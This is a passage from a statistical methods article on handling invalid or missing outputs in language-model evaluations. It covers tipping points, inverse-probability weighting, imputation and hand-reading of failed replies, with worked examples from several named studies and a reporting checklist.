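| 70% | −3.0 | −1.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| 100% | −4.3 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The estimated difference would reach +3 points if about 75% of the missing story replies and none of the missing control replies were approvals. The study's own standard is stricter because the whole confidence interval must lie within the margin. If the interval's width stayed the same, its upper end would reach +3 points if 59% of the missing story replies and 20% of the missing control replies were approvals. A gap that large still seems unlikely if the replies are missing because of server errors or missing brackets. It would be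 more plausible if the models had approved because of the story and then failed to cite a rule.

A tipping-point analysis is most useful when the evaluator has some evidence about why replies failed, because a tipping point doesn't measure how probable a scenario is. Two readers of the same table can disagree about whether 59% and 20% is far-fetched, and someone who knows nothing about the failed replies has little basis for deciding.

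### Weighting and imputation

Weighting gives more influence to valid replies from groups in which many replies failed. The evaluator estimates the probability $\hat v_i$ that a reply is valid from recorded features such as the model, the case and the condition. Each valid reply then gets a weight of $1/\hat v_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for an approval and 0 for a denial, the approval rate in a condition is

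$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i y_i / \hat v_i}{\sum_i 1 / \hat v_i}$$

where both sums run over the valid replies. In the earlier example of two cases with 100 runs each, the second case had only 50 valid replies. Each of them gets a weight of 2, which raises the approval rate from 20% to 30%.

Weighting assumes that the valid replies in a group resemble the missing ones, so it has the same limitation as the fixed case weights described earlier. For OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the reasoning models that Chun and Elkins tested, pooled drift was +0.7 points, but drift was zero in each individual case, so weighting by case and condition also gives zero. However, only 274 of the model's 360 runs produced valid replies, so without that assumption the worst-case range is about 48 points wide.

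Groups with few valid replies also make the result unstable, as they do with fixed weights. If only 15% of a group's replies are valid, each valid reply represents nearly seven replies.

Imputation fills in the missing decisions. In multiple imputation, the evaluator estimates the probability of approval from similar valid replies, uses it to draw a decision for each missing reply, and repeats the process many times to see how much the result varies. Filling in the decisions only once makes the confidence interval too narrow, because it treats them as if they had been observed.

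If the evaluator imputes missing decisions from the model, case and condition alone, the result should be close to the weighted one and fail for the same reasons. Imputation is more useful when the failed replies contain other information about the decision. For example, a reply cut off after listing a credit score below the threshold would probably have ended in a denial. The evaluator could use that partial text to predict the decision if the text relates to the decision in the same way in valid and failed replies.

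### Reading a sample of failed replies

When the failed replies still exist, reading a sample of them is usually better than making assumptions about them. The evaluator draws a random sample from each condition, and two people who don't know which condition a reply came from record whether the reply approves, denies or does neither. The share of approvals in each sample then replaces the corresponding value, $a_1$ or $a_0$, in the tipping-point formula.

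A fairly small sample of failed replies can be enough. Suppose someone read 100 failed replies from each condition of the main experiment by Chun and Elkins and found about 35% approvals in both. Each share would have a margin of error of about 9 points. But failed replies make up only about 4% of the runs, so the uncertainty in the drift would be roughly half a point either way. Reading 200 replies could therefore narrow the range from 8.3 points to about one, not counting the usual sampling error in the valid replies.

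Hand-reading doesn't help with API failures, which the evaluator should rerun with the original settings. It also works poorly if readers often disagree about what decision a reply contains, and it is impossible if the software saved only valid replies. Chun and Elkins say they will release the raw responses on publication, which would let others do this check.

### How other studies handle their losses

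In Temkit's study of earlier "yes" and "no" verdicts, 7.09% of replies were unreadable. Temkit bounded their influence by imputing answers. Giving every unreadable reply the answer that would most reduce the effect lowered it from 0.17 to 0.025 standard deviations, and the opposite assignment raised it to 0.32. The missing replies therefore couldn't change the direction of the effect, but they could greatly change its size.

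Even the direction of the result is uncertain at the lower end of the range. Temkit reports a t-statistic there with an absolute value of 2.33, which would normally count as significant, but the calculation treats 8,387 scores as independent when many of them concern the same items. Temkit estimates the effective sample size at about 870, which would reduce the statistic to roughly 0.7. With that sample size, the main estimate of 0.17 would still be clearly different from zero, but the worst-case value would not.

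The main estimate is close to the middle of the range, although Temkit says readers should treat it as the optimistic end. Temkit also notes that the realistic value is probably nearer to 0.17 than to either extreme, because the extremes would occur only if every unreadable reply shifted the result in the same direction. Many of those replies were conditional answers, so the bound describes what could have happened if the models had been forced to choose.

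Evaluators can also decide how to treat missing outputs before they see any results. Jhang fixed the missing-data rules, the hypotheses and the smallest effects of interest before the formal runs, which comprised 23,400 planned units. This prevents researchers from choosing the treatment that gives the result they prefer. A strict rule would assign each missing unit the value least favourable to the hypothesis.

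A large effect can remain under that rule even when many outputs are missing. The smallest average movement among Jhang's 15 configurations was 16.1 points, and the measure can't go below −50. About 17% of the pairs would have to be missing and take that lowest value to bring the average down to 5 points, the smallest movement of interest. If a study claims no effect, the least favourable values are those that move the average furthest from zero, so the evaluator has to check both directions.

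Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report accuracy both with and without invalid outputs. They asked four models to predict how real people had answered questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. In one version, the model returned a JSON object with a probability for each possible answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B always produced valid outputs, but the smaller models often failed:

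| Model and survey | Invalid outputs | Accuracy among valid outputs | Accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, US survey | 57% | 51% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, world survey | 85% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, world survey | 40% | 27% | 16% |

Chen and colleagues describe the two accuracy figures as bounds, but only the lower one is a true bound. Counting every invalid output as correct would put Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the US survey at about 79%, well above the 59% achieved by predicting the most common answer among people with similar demographics. Counting invalid outputs as wrong still suits a test of whether companies can rely on such predictions, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted in another format.

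The 100-token limit on all outputs may have caused some of the failures. A JSON object with ten probabilities could use most of that limit. The object evidently fits, since two models never failed, but a model that began with an introductory sentence might have run out of space. Reading a few dozen failed outputs would show whether this happened.

A study can also exclude invalid outputs but report how common they were. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how 32 models assign responsibility and blame to people in short stories. They excluded invalid answers from accuracy, but published the share of valid outputs alongside the full results and warned that high agreement with human judgments doesn't mean a model reliably gives a usable answer. For rankings of several people in one story, one invalid answer removes the whole story, much as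 one invalid reply removes a matched pair from a flip rate.

The validity rates depend on a lenient parser. The possible answers were "high", "medium", "low" and "no". If the parser found no answer in the requested format, it used the last of these words that appeared anywhere in the reply. A sentence such as "she had no way of knowing" could therefore count as the answer "no".

The study is more thorough about another kind of exclusion. Yu and colleagues started with 8,800 questions and removed 1,161 on which two experts disagreed. They report that this removed 10.6% of the questions in the part of the benchmark based on constructed stories and 17.2% in the part based on real ones. They also compare the mix of story features before and after the removal. Evaluators could publish the same comparison for invalid outputs. It would reveal losses concentrated in certain cases, but it couldn't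 recover the removed judgments, a limit the researchers acknowledge for their own filter.

### What to report

A study that discards model outputs should report:

- **Counts at every stage.** For each model and condition, give the number of runs planned, returned, valid and analysed, and the number of complete pairs if the study reports flip rates. List runs set aside for other checks separately from failures.
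- **First-attempt failures by cause.** Separate API errors, truncation, malformed JSON, refusals and replies with no permitted decision, and say how many runs the software retried.
- **The rules for missing outputs.** State what counted as valid and how the analysis treated everything else, and say whether the researchers chose these rules before seeing the results.
- **The worst-case range next to the main estimate.** If it crosses the equivalence margin, add the tipping point. Use trimming bounds only with a reason to believe that the condition affects validity in one direction.
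- **What the failed replies contained.** Read a random sample from each condition without knowing which is which, and publish the raw replies so that others can repeat the check.
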